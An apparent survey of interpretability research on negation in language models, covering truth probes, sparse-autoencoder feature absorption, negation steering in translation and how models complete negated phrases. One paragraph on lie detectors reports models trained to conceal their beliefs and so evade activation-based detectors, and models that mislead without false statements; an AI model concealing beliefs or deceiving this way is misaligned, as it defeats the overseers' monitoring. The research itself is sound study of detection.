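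The formula also explains why earlier probes failed. A probe that sees only affirmative statements can't distinguish $t$ from $b$, so it uses the sum $w = v_G + v_P$. If the two directions are perpendicular, its score for a statement, after subtracting $\mu$, is

$$t\,\big(\|v_G\|^2 + \|v_P\|^2\big) \ \text{without "not"}, \qquad t\,\big(\|v_G\|^2 - \|v_P\|^2\big) \ \text{with "not"}.$$

Whether the probe works on negated statements depends on which direction is longer. The table gives the probe's scores in three made-up cases where each activation has two numbers.

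| Statement | $v_G = (1,0)$, $v_P = (0,2)$ | $v_G = (1,0)$, $v_P = (0,1)$ | $v_G = (2,0)$, $v_P = (0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Paris is in Australia | −5 | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in France | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Australia | −3 | 0 | 3 |

The probe classifies the affirmative statements correctly in every column. It classifies the negated ones backwards when base truth is stronger, does not separate them when base truth and truth are equally strong, and classifies them correctly when truth is stronger. A different probe, with $w = v_G$, would classify all four statements correctly in all three columns.

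### How the reversal disappears across the layers

Bürger and colleagues studied a single layer, while Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on affirmative statements about cities, then tested them on negated ones. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one.

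From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. These probes were still informative, because someone who knew which statements were negated could reverse the probes' answers on them and be right nearly every time. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on negated statements without this reversal.

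To explain the change, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each of Bürger's two directions. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 0.38 of it and the general direction for about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues chose for a very similar model, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more, and the polarity-sensitive direction's share was shrinking. If these shares are roughly proportional to the squared lengths in the formula above, the affirmative probe's score on a negated statement at layer 7 should be about −0.6 times its score on an affirmative one. At layer 12, it should be about zero. The three columns of the table would then roughly correspond to three stages in the same model, which also matches the rotation that Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2-13B.

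An AUROC near 0 among negated statements requires information about the fact itself, which base truth supplies. A probe for polarity would give all negated statements about the same score, so its AUROC among them would be near 0.5. Poulis and colleagues therefore can't be quite right when they describe the early probes as mainly capturing a sentence's polarity.

These results suggest that the model first links Paris with France and only later represents whether the whole sentence is true. This order resembles the one Fischler and colleagues inferred from people's brain responses. But the growth of the general direction doesn't show which attention or feed-forward blocks produce it. High accuracy in early layers from a probe trained only on negated statements wouldn't show this either, because the probe could succeed by reversing the truth value of each statement without its negation.

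In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, the reversal lasts at least until halfway through the network. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports that at layer 14 of 28, a direction estimated from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, estimated from both, reached 0.954 on the negated facts. So this layer contained information about the truth of negated statements, although base truth was more prominent. The main direction of difference between true and false statements was also estimated from a mix of affirmative and negated statements, without polarity labels. At the next layer, this direction was almost parallel to the polarity-sensitive one, with a cosine of 0.959, compared with 0.157 for the general one.

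Levinstein and Herrmann's results fit this account less well. Their probes were partly reversed in the last nine layers of LLaMA-30B, although truth should have overtaken base truth well before those layers. They read the activation at the last word instead of the full stop, but this probably isn't the reason, since it made little difference in their initial tests. LLaMA-30B is an older model, and the probes were nonlinear and covered more varied facts, so any of these differences might explain the result.

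### Whether better models are more consistent

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that probes fail on negated statements more because of the language models than because of the probes themselves. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on negated versions of the same facts. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

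| Model | Layer | Topics with success, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 12, 13 | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 13, 13 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version | 12, 13 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 33 | 6 |

The choice of probe made almost no difference for the more capable models. Probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on affirmative statements about animals, compared with 1.0 on the trained model, so the truth direction could not have come from the probes alone.

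The trend is plausible, but Bao and colleagues tested each model at only one layer, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12 or 13, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. A probe trained on affirmative statements should be close to chance there, and small differences between topics could move it above or below chance. The score of four topics out of six may therefore depend more on the choice of layer than on the model's capability. A larger model might also just reach the same stage earlier relative to its depth.

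Llama-2-7B failed on all six topics, but Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found a clear truth direction in its layer 16, which is a more direct reason for caution. For each city, they recorded the activations of four statements, which affirmed or denied that the city was in the correct country or an incorrect one. They looked for directions along which these four activations differed a lot but summed to roughly zero. This didn't require truth labels. The strongest direction separated true statements from false ones, the second separated them by whether they would be true without any negation, and the third separated affirmative statements from negated ones.

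So this model did represent all three quantities, $t$, $b$ and $p$, and a probe trained only on affirmative statements at an earlier layer could easily have missed $t$. Schouten and Bloem also stress that the three directions are perpendicular, but their method can only return perpendicular directions. Finding three directions is also unsurprising, because the averages of four groups can differ along at most three. But the method did not guarantee that each direction would match one of the three properties instead of a mixture, or that truth would come first.

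Some evidence that larger models are more consistent comes from statements without "not". Marks and Tegmark compared statements like "x is larger than y" with statements like "x is smaller than y". In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for the two kinds, while in LLaMA-2-70B they separated in the same direction. These statements contain no negation cue, so the smaller model's reversal can't come from failing to process one. It may be a more general effect of representing which things go together before representing whether a claim about them is true.

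### Statements that are neither true nor false

The formula with $t = \pm 1$ treats falsehood as the exact opposite of truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, challenge this assumption with 16 models and three sets of statements, about half of them negated. Some of the statements use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A model has no basis for accepting this statement $\phi$ or its negation, but a probe with only two answers in effect assumes that

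$$P(\phi) = 1 - P(\neg\phi),$$

so weak support for one has to count as strong support for the other. This matters for negation in particular. If a model stored "I have no evidence that Staakess is in Marbate" in the same way as "that is false", reversing the sign for "not" would turn ignorance into a confident denial.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained separate classifiers for true, false and neither, using every token in a statement instead of only the last. They report that the models do not encode truth and falsehood symmetrically, and that statements in the "neither" class have a distinct signal. Common two-way probes sometimes did worse than asking the model directly.

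A third class complicates the comparison between true and false. Suppose true statements are at $(1, 0)$, false ones at $(-1, 0)$ and those in the third class at $(0, 1)$. True and false are then exact opposites. But the direction to the true statements from the average of the other two groups is $(1.5, -0.5)$, while the direction for false statements is $(-1.5, -0.5)$, which is not its opposite. Asymmetric directions from separate classifiers therefore don't, on their own, show that truth and falsehood are asymmetric.

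### Using probes to detect false statements

A probe trained only on affirmative statements can do worse than chance on negated ones. At a layer where base truth dominates, it would label "Paris is not in Australia" false and "Paris is not in France" true. Testing it only on statements without negation would not reveal this problem. The remedy is to train on both polarities and report the accuracy for each separately. *Social Priors* (2026) did so for Bürger's general direction in Qwen3-32B and obtained an AUROC of 1.0 within affirmative and within negated statements.

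A probe with a high AUROC can still make many errors. When *Social Priors* applied the same direction to 200 new statements in each of 15 models, the median AUROC was 0.96, but the median detection rate was 50% with the threshold set to allow false alarms in 1% of cases. The wording around a statement also affects the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a fact about a city and "Answer:" after it. In early and middle layers, this made the truth direction nearly perpendicular to the one for the bare statement, and probes trained on bare statements did much worse at certain layers. When they kept the question but left out "Answer:", the two directions stayed closely aligned.

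Negation is also only one of many properties that can vary independently of truth. When Schouten and Bloem applied their method to COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, the strongest direction separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones, a problem that balancing the training data for "not" would not have fixed. The second strongest direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy.

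Recent tests of lie detectors have found further problems of the same kind. Bürger and colleagues' detector, trained on both affirmative and negated statements, reached 95% accuracy on lies that models told in realistic scenarios. But *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger, 2026) tested eight probes on 8,916 answers from models playing characters such as conspiracy theorists, and many of the probes failed, especially when they had to tell right from wrong answers given by the same character. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to conceal what they believed, and every detector based on activations or output probabilities performed much worse on them. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can mislead people without stating anything false, so even a perfect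 truth probe would not detect every deception.

### From reading a truth value to using it

A probe can work out whether a sentence is true from whether its un-negated form is true and whether it is negated, even if the model doesn't use the result to produce its own answers. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to forecasting stock prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong.

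Marks and Tegmark also intervened on LLaMA-2-13B, using a truth direction estimated from affirmative and negated statements about cities. Adding this direction to the model's activations at the end of false statements closed 85% of the gap between its responses to false and true statements, and subtracting it from true statements closed 97%. A direction estimated from text with probable and improbable endings, which had nothing to do with facts, still closed 70% and 54%, respectively. They tested both directions only on affirmative statements about Spanish words, where truth and base truth are the same. The experiment therefore shows that the model uses something related to truth, but not that it uses the truth of negated sentences.

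The causal evidence is much better for polarity. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* estimated a negation direction from 150 pairs of sentences in each of four languages and added it while six models translated other sentences. Adding the direction inserted a negation in 60–99% of cases, depending on the model and language, and subtracting it removed a negation in 75–100%. Random directions typically had no effect.

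The general truth direction might be a combination of several narrower features rather than a single one. A reader raised this possibility in an Alignment Forum discussion of *Truth is Universal*, since the direction might then fail on new kinds of text, such as French. The response was that nobody could rule this out without testing every possible change, though the direction had worked on new topics and new types of statement.

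Truth probes also test a different ability from the one needed to complete a sentence. They read an activation after the model has processed the whole statement, when it can already compare "France" with "Paris" and "not". To complete "The city of Paris is not in", the model has to use "not" before any country appears, and lower the score of the country it would otherwise predict. LLaMA-2-70B ranked "France" first among countries at that point. A model can therefore rank a false ending above true ones and still represent the sentence as false after processing that ending.

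## What sparse features show about hierarchy and negation

The order of difficulty partly reverses in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns its own dictionary of features. Hierarchy looks tidy in a model's output vectors but distorts the SAE's dictionary, so a feature for "animal" may fail to activate for a robin. In each of three models, a single feature is enough to control whether a translated sentence comes out affirmative or negated, although negation ought to be awkward for an SAE too, because a feature's strength can't be negative.

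### How a "bird" feature absorbs "animal"

Suppose a small SAE has one feature for animals. A larger SAE may replace it with narrower features for birds, fish and mammals, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an example in Gemma-2-2B, where one feature responded to a lowercase "l" at the start of a token and another to a capital "L". Anyone who finds all the narrower features can still recover the broad category. But the larger SAE no longer has a single feature for that category, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the broad category may be the one that matters for the model's behaviour.

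Chanin and colleagues also identified a more troublesome outcome called feature absorption. The animal feature still responds to most animals but stops responding to birds, because the bird feature now also supplies the animal direction.

The cause is the penalty on feature strengths. Suppose each activation has two numbers, with the animal direction at $(1, 0)$ and the step from animal to bird at $(0, 1)$. One dictionary could contain these two directions, while another could contain $(1, 0)$ for "animal" and $(1, 1)$ for "bird". The table shows the strengths each dictionary needs, assuming dogs have no feature of their own.

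| Token | Activation | Separate features (animal, bird step) | With absorption (animal, bird) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| robin | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| hammer | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. For a robin, however, the strengths add up to 2 with separate features and 1 with absorption, and the penalty is proportional to this sum. (Many SAEs keep every direction at length 1. The bird strength is then 1.41, which is still below 2.)

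The animal feature can be off for a robin because an SAE calculates a feature's strength with weights that are separate from the feature's direction. With weights $(1, -1)$ and negative results set to zero, the animal feature has a strength of 1 for the dog and 0 for the robin. Its direction still means "animal", but it now switches on only for animals that are not birds. So an SAE trained on a hierarchy can end up containing a negation.

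Chanin and colleagues prove the general result for perpendicular directions. Let $\delta$ run from 0 for no absorption to 1 for complete absorption, and let $p_{\text{bird}}$ and $p_{\text{other}}$ be the proportions of tokens that are about birds and about other animals. The average sum of the two strengths is

$$p_{\text{bird}}\,(2-\delta) + p_{\text{other}},$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, while the reconstruction error stays at zero. If 5% of tokens concern birds and 20% other animals, complete absorption lowers the sum from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof needs birds always to be animals and the bird step to be perpendicular to "animal". These are the properties that made hierarchy look so orderly in Park and colleagues' work, and the absorbed direction $(1, 1)$ is what they would call the bird vector.

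Small experiments match the proof. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations built from four known directions. When the directions appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one appeared only together with another, the SAE showed absorption. In a run where the amount of the broader concept varied, absorption was partial, and the strength of the broader concept's feature dropped from 1.00 to 0.22 when the narrower concept was present. Some absorption occurred even when the narrower concept appeared without the broader one 5% of the time. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, reports that partial absorption is common in real dictionaries too.

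### Absorption in real dictionaries

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in a language model using spelling, because the right answer is known for every token. An SAE for an early layer of Gemma-2-2B had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It switched on for most such words but not for "short", which had its own feature. The "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's. But it was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction.

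Removing the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. Removing it no longer had a significant effect once the researchers had taken the "starts with S" component out of the feature's direction. The model was therefore using spelling information that the SAE had included in the "short" feature.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested. It was more common in SAEs that had larger dictionaries or allowed fewer features per token. Their count is probably too low because it includes only cases where the main feature is completely off and one other feature has by far the largest effect on the answer.

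"Short" implies "starts with S" in the same way that "bird" implies "animal", although spelling is not a taxonomy. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) illustrates absorption with India and Asia. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to ordinary meaning, from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature did not respond to "Lily", which had a separate feature.

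The gap is in the SAE and doesn't show that the model has lost the information that Lily is female or that a robin is an animal. In the two-number example, the robin's activation is $(1, 1)$ whichever dictionary describes it, and a linear probe with weights $(1, 0)$ gives the robin and the dog the same score. But someone who used the animal feature to find every mention of an animal would still miss the robins.

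### Dictionaries that keep the broad concepts

Bussmann and colleagues reduce absorption by training several nested dictionaries at once, like Russian dolls. In their main experiment, on Gemma-2-2B, the smallest dictionary contains the first 2,048 features, the next contains the first 6,144, and the largest contains all 65,536. Each has to reconstruct the activation without help from the features outside it, and training minimises the sum of their errors:

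$$\sum_{m} \|h - \hat h_m\|^2,$$

where $\hat h_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features.

Suppose the smallest dictionary includes an "animal" feature but no "bird" feature. If the animal feature is on for a robin, this dictionary reconstructs $(1, 1)$ as $(1, 0)$, with a squared error of 1. If absorption has switched the feature off, the reconstruction is $(0, 0)$ and the squared error is 2. Absorption now increases the reconstruction error, because the small dictionary has no bird feature to supply the missing animal component.

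The table compares these nested SAEs with a standard design at the same average of 40 active features per token.

| | Standard SAE | Nested SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The nested version also took about 50% longer to train. In the children's stories, it avoided the gap at "Lily", with one feature for all female words and narrower ones for particular names. On most measures it improved or held steady as the dictionary grew, whereas other designs often got worse. The absorption rates again concern letters, so they don't show how well nesting preserves hypernyms several levels up, such as "organism". Chanin and colleagues had suggested an alternative, building the hierarchy into the penalty itself, but did not test it.

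### Why "not a bird" can't be a negative amount of "bird"

Reversing the signs of a linear bird probe's weights turns it into a probe for non-birds, but an SAE feature can't be reversed this way because its strength can't fall below zero. The bird feature is already at zero for a hammer, so it can't go any lower for something that a sentence explicitly says is not a bird.

Suppose a model represented "not a bird" by moving the activation backwards along the bird step, to $(0, -1)$. Every positive multiple of $(0, 1)$ is further from this point than zero is, so the SAE would need another feature with direction $(0, -1)$. It might learn one if such activations were common, but explicit denials that something is a bird are presumably rare, and Korznikov and colleagues found that most kinds of SAE recover only the common directions.

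Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that the same restriction splits a single axis of opposites, such as male–female, into two features, or loses one end altogether. Their SAE keeps the strengths furthest from zero, whether positive or negative, and one of its features is positive at "man" and negative at "woman". They report that this design reconstructed activations better than two standard ones across four language models. By contrast, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that allowing negative strengths reduced the reconstruction error by around 30–40% on artificial activations but increased it in both real models, perhaps because of differences in training.

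Language models seem to have axes with two meaningful ends. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 axes from pairs of opposites such as "good" and "bad", then placed 360 words along them. In two Llama models, the words' positions correlated with people's ratings of the same words, with correlations ranging from just over 0.3 for the weakest axis to more than 0.8 for the strongest.

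Signed features would help more with "cold" than with "not a bird", because the two ends of a signed axis represent opposites, such as hot and cold, while "not a bird" covers everything that isn't a bird.

As with convex regions, a model can avoid the problem by leaving the bird feature on and marking polarity separately. The dictionary then needs a feature for negation rather than one for every negated concept. But Zhou and colleagues also found features that promote alternatives to a negated word.

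### Adding and removing "not" in translation

In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues looked for such a mark of polarity in six models. They used GPT-5.4-mini to write 350 pairs of short sentences in each of English, Vietnamese, French and Chinese. The sentences in a pair differ only in the negation cue, as in "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and "We will finish the chapter tonight". Each negated verb or adjective appears in only one of the sets used for estimating, tuning and testing.

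From 150 pairs in a language, the researchers calculated a steering vector $d$, the average activation for the negated sentences minus the average for the affirmative ones. They took both activations at the word under negation, here "finish". Because this token is the same in both sentences, the difference can't come from the starting vector of "not". It has to come from information that attention has carried over from "not". (Chinese is a partial exception, since some tokens contain both the cue and the verb.)

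They then added or subtracted a multiple of $d$ at one layer, at every token of a sentence the model was translating. An edit counted as a success only if the translation had the intended polarity, was in the right language, was not degenerate text and otherwise kept the sentence's content. The researchers left out sentences whose polarity the model got wrong without any edit.

They also tested single SAE features in the three models with suitable public SAEs. They ranked features by how much stronger they were in negated English sentences than in affirmative ones, tried the top ten at each promising layer one at a time, and kept the best. Adding that feature's direction, scaled to match the size of the edit with $d$, worked about as well as $d$ in Gemma and Qwen. The table gives the percentage of attempts that successfully added or removed negation, by source language.

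| Model | What the researchers added or subtracted | English | Vietnamese | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Average difference | 87, 77 | 65, 82 | 82, 99 | 85, 96 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Average difference | 98, 88 | 83, 96 | 92, 94 | 99, 98 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Average difference | 99, 95 | 93, 97 | 84, 100 | 98, 97 |
| Qwen3-4B | Average difference | 91, 93 | 78, 96 | 60, 98 | 97, 96 |
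| Qwen3.5-9B | Average difference | 98, 93 | 97, 94 | 95, 98 | 99, 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Average difference | 95, 91 | 86, 75 | 87, 95 | 95, 96 |
| Gemma-3-4B | One feature | 96, 91 | 91, 96 | 97, 95 | 95, 95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | One feature | 97, 95 | 93, 94 | 99, 97 | 96, 98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | One feature | 84, 91 | 72, 57 | 87, 92 | 90, 82 |

Random directions of the same size typically added no negations but removed them from up to 8% of sentences. Since a random disturbance can evidently make a model drop a "not", the successful additions are more convincing than the successful removals.

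The edits were also larger than anything the models would normally produce. The researchers multiplied $d$ by 2, 4 or 6, so even the smallest edit was twice the average natural difference, and they applied each edit to the whole sentence. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can control polarity, but it is weaker evidence of how much the models depend on it in ordinary use. Polarity was easier to detect than to change. Linear probes detected it perfectly in the middle layers and did well over a much wider range of layers than the range where edits worked best.

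### One "not" for several languages

A direction estimated from one language usually worked in the others. The English direction added negation in 48–100% of cases and removed it in 77–99%, depending on the model and the language. Some transfers were much weaker. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the French direction removed negation from only 43% of English sentences.

Directions from different languages had cosines of 0.48–0.82. The raw cosines for some models were higher but misleading. In Gemma-3-4B, the average was 0.96, but one coordinate accounted for 86–93% of each direction's squared length. When Nguyen and colleagues set that coordinate to zero, the average fell to 0.64, while the success rates of the edits hardly changed. The higher average was almost entirely due to a coordinate unrelated to negation.

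The single features transferred well too, although the researchers had chosen them using only English. In Gemma and Qwen, they added or removed negation in at least 87% of cases in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian. They also worked on 216 longer, natural sentences, with success rates above 90%. An AI model judged those results, and human checkers agreed with it 94% of the time. In nearly all the disagreements, the AI judge marked a success and the human did not, so the rates may be slightly too high.

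These findings seem to conflict with *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025). Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues trained probes for grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense in up to 23 languages, and identified the 32 SAE features that most affected each probe. For some properties, the overlap between languages reached 50%. They say only that negation was one of the few properties for which their two models differed. Nguyen and colleagues describe the sharing they found for negation as weak.

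Both results could be right. If two languages each have 32 features and share one, the combined list contains 63 features and the overlap is $1/63$, less than 2%. That one feature could still control negation in both languages. Brinkmann and colleagues also measured effects on a probe rather than on the model's output, and they noticed that features with a large effect on a probe didn't always affect the output. They also edited translations, but only for tense, gender and number.

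However, a feature that works across languages is not typical. Nguyen and colleagues cite another 2026 study, which found that most features that recur across languages do not have the same effect in each. In their own tests, most candidate features had little effect on polarity, even though all ranked highly for responding to negated sentences.

### What the "not" features respond to

The three chosen features differ in what they respond to. Gemma's responds mainly to the negation cue itself, Llama's mostly to other tokens in a negated sentence, often the full stop, and Qwen's to both. Gemma's feature passes the first of the four tests of "The animal in the box is not a bird" by detecting the cue, while Llama's is closer to a record that the sentence as a whole is negated.

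A general negation feature could also suffer from absorption, because "cannot" implies negation just as "bird" implies "animal". Gemma's feature showed no sign of this in the English sentences used to estimate the direction, where it switched on at all 132 occurrences of "not" and all 18 of "cannot". But those were the only English cues in the data, and the general feature might be off for "never" or "un-" if the dictionary has separate features for them.

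The feature also sometimes activates when it shouldn't. In Chinese, it activated on the word for "very" 41 times in affirmative sentences and 3 times in negated ones, apparently because "very" appears where the negation cue would otherwise be.

### Control over "not" without the right conclusion

The features show that, at least in these models and for simple sentences, polarity is represented in a form that later layers use. The lack of a usable representation of "not" therefore can't explain every error.

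But a translator can translate "not" without working out what follows from it. Strengthening Gemma's feature in an early layer may do little more than adding "not" to the sentence would. If the model draws the wrong conclusion from a typed "not", there is no reason to expect a better one from strengthening the feature. Flan-T5, which called almost every negated sentence false, could have made the same errors even with a perfect negation feature.

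The translations in which an edit turned "unclear" into "clear" don't extend the result far, because the Chinese sentences contained an explicit cue that the edit may have cancelled. Nguyen and colleagues limit their claims to translation, and to verbs and adjectives negated by an explicit word. They leave prefixes like "un-" and words like "fail" and "lack" for later work. They also chose the size of each edit by trial and error and examined only one feature per model.

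MoNLI, the set of inferences about flowers and plants, would provide a harder test. One could strengthen the negation feature in both sentences of an affirmative pair and check how the model's answer changes. If the first sentence is "The children are holding flowers" and the second is "The children are holding plants", the answer should change from "entailment" to "neutral". With the sentences in the opposite order, it should change from "neutral" to "entailment". A model that treats negation only as a reason to answer "no" could get the first change right but would miss the second.

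## How models complete a negated phrase, and why they fail

A model must do more to complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" than to preserve the "not" in a translation. It has to choose a word other than "frog", which "amphibian" strongly suggests. Two studies from 2026 traced this computation inside language models. Both found that information about "not" reaches the position where the model predicts the next word and shifts the scores in the right direction, but often not far enough to change the answer. The studies differ on what produces the shift and why it is often too small.

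### "An animal that is not an amphibian"

Zhou and colleagues compiled 162 questions about things that are not in some category, half of them written with GPT-4's help. They phrased each question in four ways, such as "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:", which gave 648 items. Each item also has an affirmative version with "indeed" in place of "not". Each version has one right answer, such as "dog" for the negated example above and "frog" for its affirmative version.

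A model gets a prompt right if it gives the right answer a higher score than the wrong one. The researchers also measured sensitivity, the share of items in which replacing "indeed" with "not" moves the scores in the right direction by any amount. A model can therefore be sensitive to the negation and still answer wrongly, a case that Ettinger's test of BERT couldn't detect.

The table gives the results in percent for six base models with about 7 billion parameters each. The last two columns come from an experiment described below.

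| Model | Affirmative prompts | Negated prompts | Sensitivity | Negated prompts, late attention disabled | Disabled from layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 | 18 of 32 |
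| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 | 21 of 32 |

The models' accuracy of about 50% on the negated prompts suggests that they respond to negation, even though guessing would give a similar score. A model that ignored both "not" and "indeed" would choose the same word in both versions, so it would be right on only 4–8% of the negated prompts. The models' sensitivity confirms that they respond to the negation. When Zhou and colleagues replaced each item's real answers with two arbitrary words, the average shift was smaller than with the real answers in all 500 repetitions. Some of the shift may come from "indeed" favouring "frog" rather than "not" counting against it, since the test compares the two words directly.

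They also tested copies of OLMo-2 saved at different stages of pretraining. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply at first, then rose and levelled off. Zhang and colleagues' explanation of the U-shaped curve for model size would also fit this curve if models learn facts before they learn to make enough use of "not". But OLMo-2 was already sensitive to negation early in training, so its errors at that stage did not come from failing to detect the word.

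### From "not" to "mammal"

In the first few layers, attention carries information about "not" to the word it negates. By layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, a simple classifier reading the activation at the end of "amphibian" could distinguish prompts containing "not" from those containing "indeed" almost perfectly. At this stage, the activation may hold little more than "amphibian" and a marker for the negation.

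Attention in the middle layers then brings information to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. To find which layers matter, Zhou and colleagues disabled attention at that token in a few layers at a time, by restricting the token to attend only to itself and the first token. The first token carries almost no information, and heads already direct much of their attention to it when no other token is relevant. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling attention around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts. Zhou and colleagues found the same layers when they replaced the attention output with the output from the affirmative prompt.

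To see what these layers contribute, the researchers applied the logit lens to the output of attention alone. This produced "solid" for "not a gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". They call this mechanism construction, because the model seems to build a representation of "not Y" and pass it on. The alternative is suppression, in which the model first raises the scores of everything that fits X and then lowers the scores of whatever is Y.

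Zhou and colleagues used a second language model, gpt-oss-120b, to look for both mechanisms in the middle layers. In over 80% of examples, it found at least one word related to "not Y" among the ten that attention promoted most at each layer. In over 30%, it found one related to Y among the words that attention pushed down most. Both percentages peaked at layer 14. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model they studied uses both mechanisms, but mainly constructs "not Y".

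The 80% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. The search covered ten words in each of nine layers, and many words name something that isn't a gas. The instructions told gpt-oss-120b to exclude weak connections but to count "remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable". Running the same search on affirmative prompts would show how often such words appear without a negation.

In the last step, feed-forward blocks turn the constructed representation into an answer. For the prompt about gases, a sparse-autoencoder feature at layer 22 promoted "metal" and "silver", which are examples of solids. For operating systems that are not open source, a feature at layer 21 promoted "Windows". But there is less evidence for this step than for the earlier ones. The researchers inspected about 20 prompts by hand, with about 50 features for each, and found features like these for only 8 of the prompts.

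An analysis of GPT-2 Small, a much older model with 12 layers, also points to the middle of the network. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) compared 12,000 pairs of sentences and found that a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6 had the largest effect on how the model's predictions differed with and without negation. The role of these heads is less clear. The study's score is the log-probability of a word after the affirmative text minus its log-probability after the negated text, and it treats a positive score as a failure. But a positive score for "Paris" in a text about the capital of France means that "not" made "Paris" less likely, which is surely correct. Removing the heads raised the score on the study's own sentences and very slightly lowered it on a public dataset, from 0.762 to 0.755.

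### What late attention adds

Disabling attention around layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B, just after the layers that handle negation, improved the answers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to shortcut heads, which promote words associated with "amphibian" even when "not" precedes it.

They then disabled attention from a given layer to the end of the network, trying each layer as the starting point. As the table above shows, the best starting point raised accuracy on negated prompts by 8–21 percentage points. By that layer, accuracy on affirmative prompts had almost reached its normal level, so disabling attention from there on reduced it only slightly. Skipping the remaining layers altogether helped less, with accuracies of 54–62%, perhaps because this also removes the feed-forward blocks that turn "solid" into "metal".

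The researchers chose the best layer using the same prompts they report results for, so the reported gains are somewhat inflated. Even with that advantage, about a third of the answers remained wrong, so late attention explains at most part of the failure. The experiment also can't show that the late heads form a separate mechanism that competes with negation. They may be ordinary fact-recall heads, which help with most prompts but which "not" should have suppressed here.

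### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, call it "negation blindness" when a model answers a question correctly, then gives the same reply to its negation. Yoon and colleagues measured this in six open-weight models and two commercial ones. They inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six benchmarks, which cover general facts, reasoning about invented people and places, and the contents of pictures. An AI judge then removed unclear items, leaving 105,048 pairs of questions.

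The rate of repetition ranged from 37% to 71% across models, and was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Within the Gemma 3 family, the larger model did better, with a rate of 37% at 27 billion parameters compared with 61% at 4 billion. When the models changed their answer, they nearly always stayed within the right category. For example, when asked what is not the capital of Spain, they named another city rather than something like a fruit.

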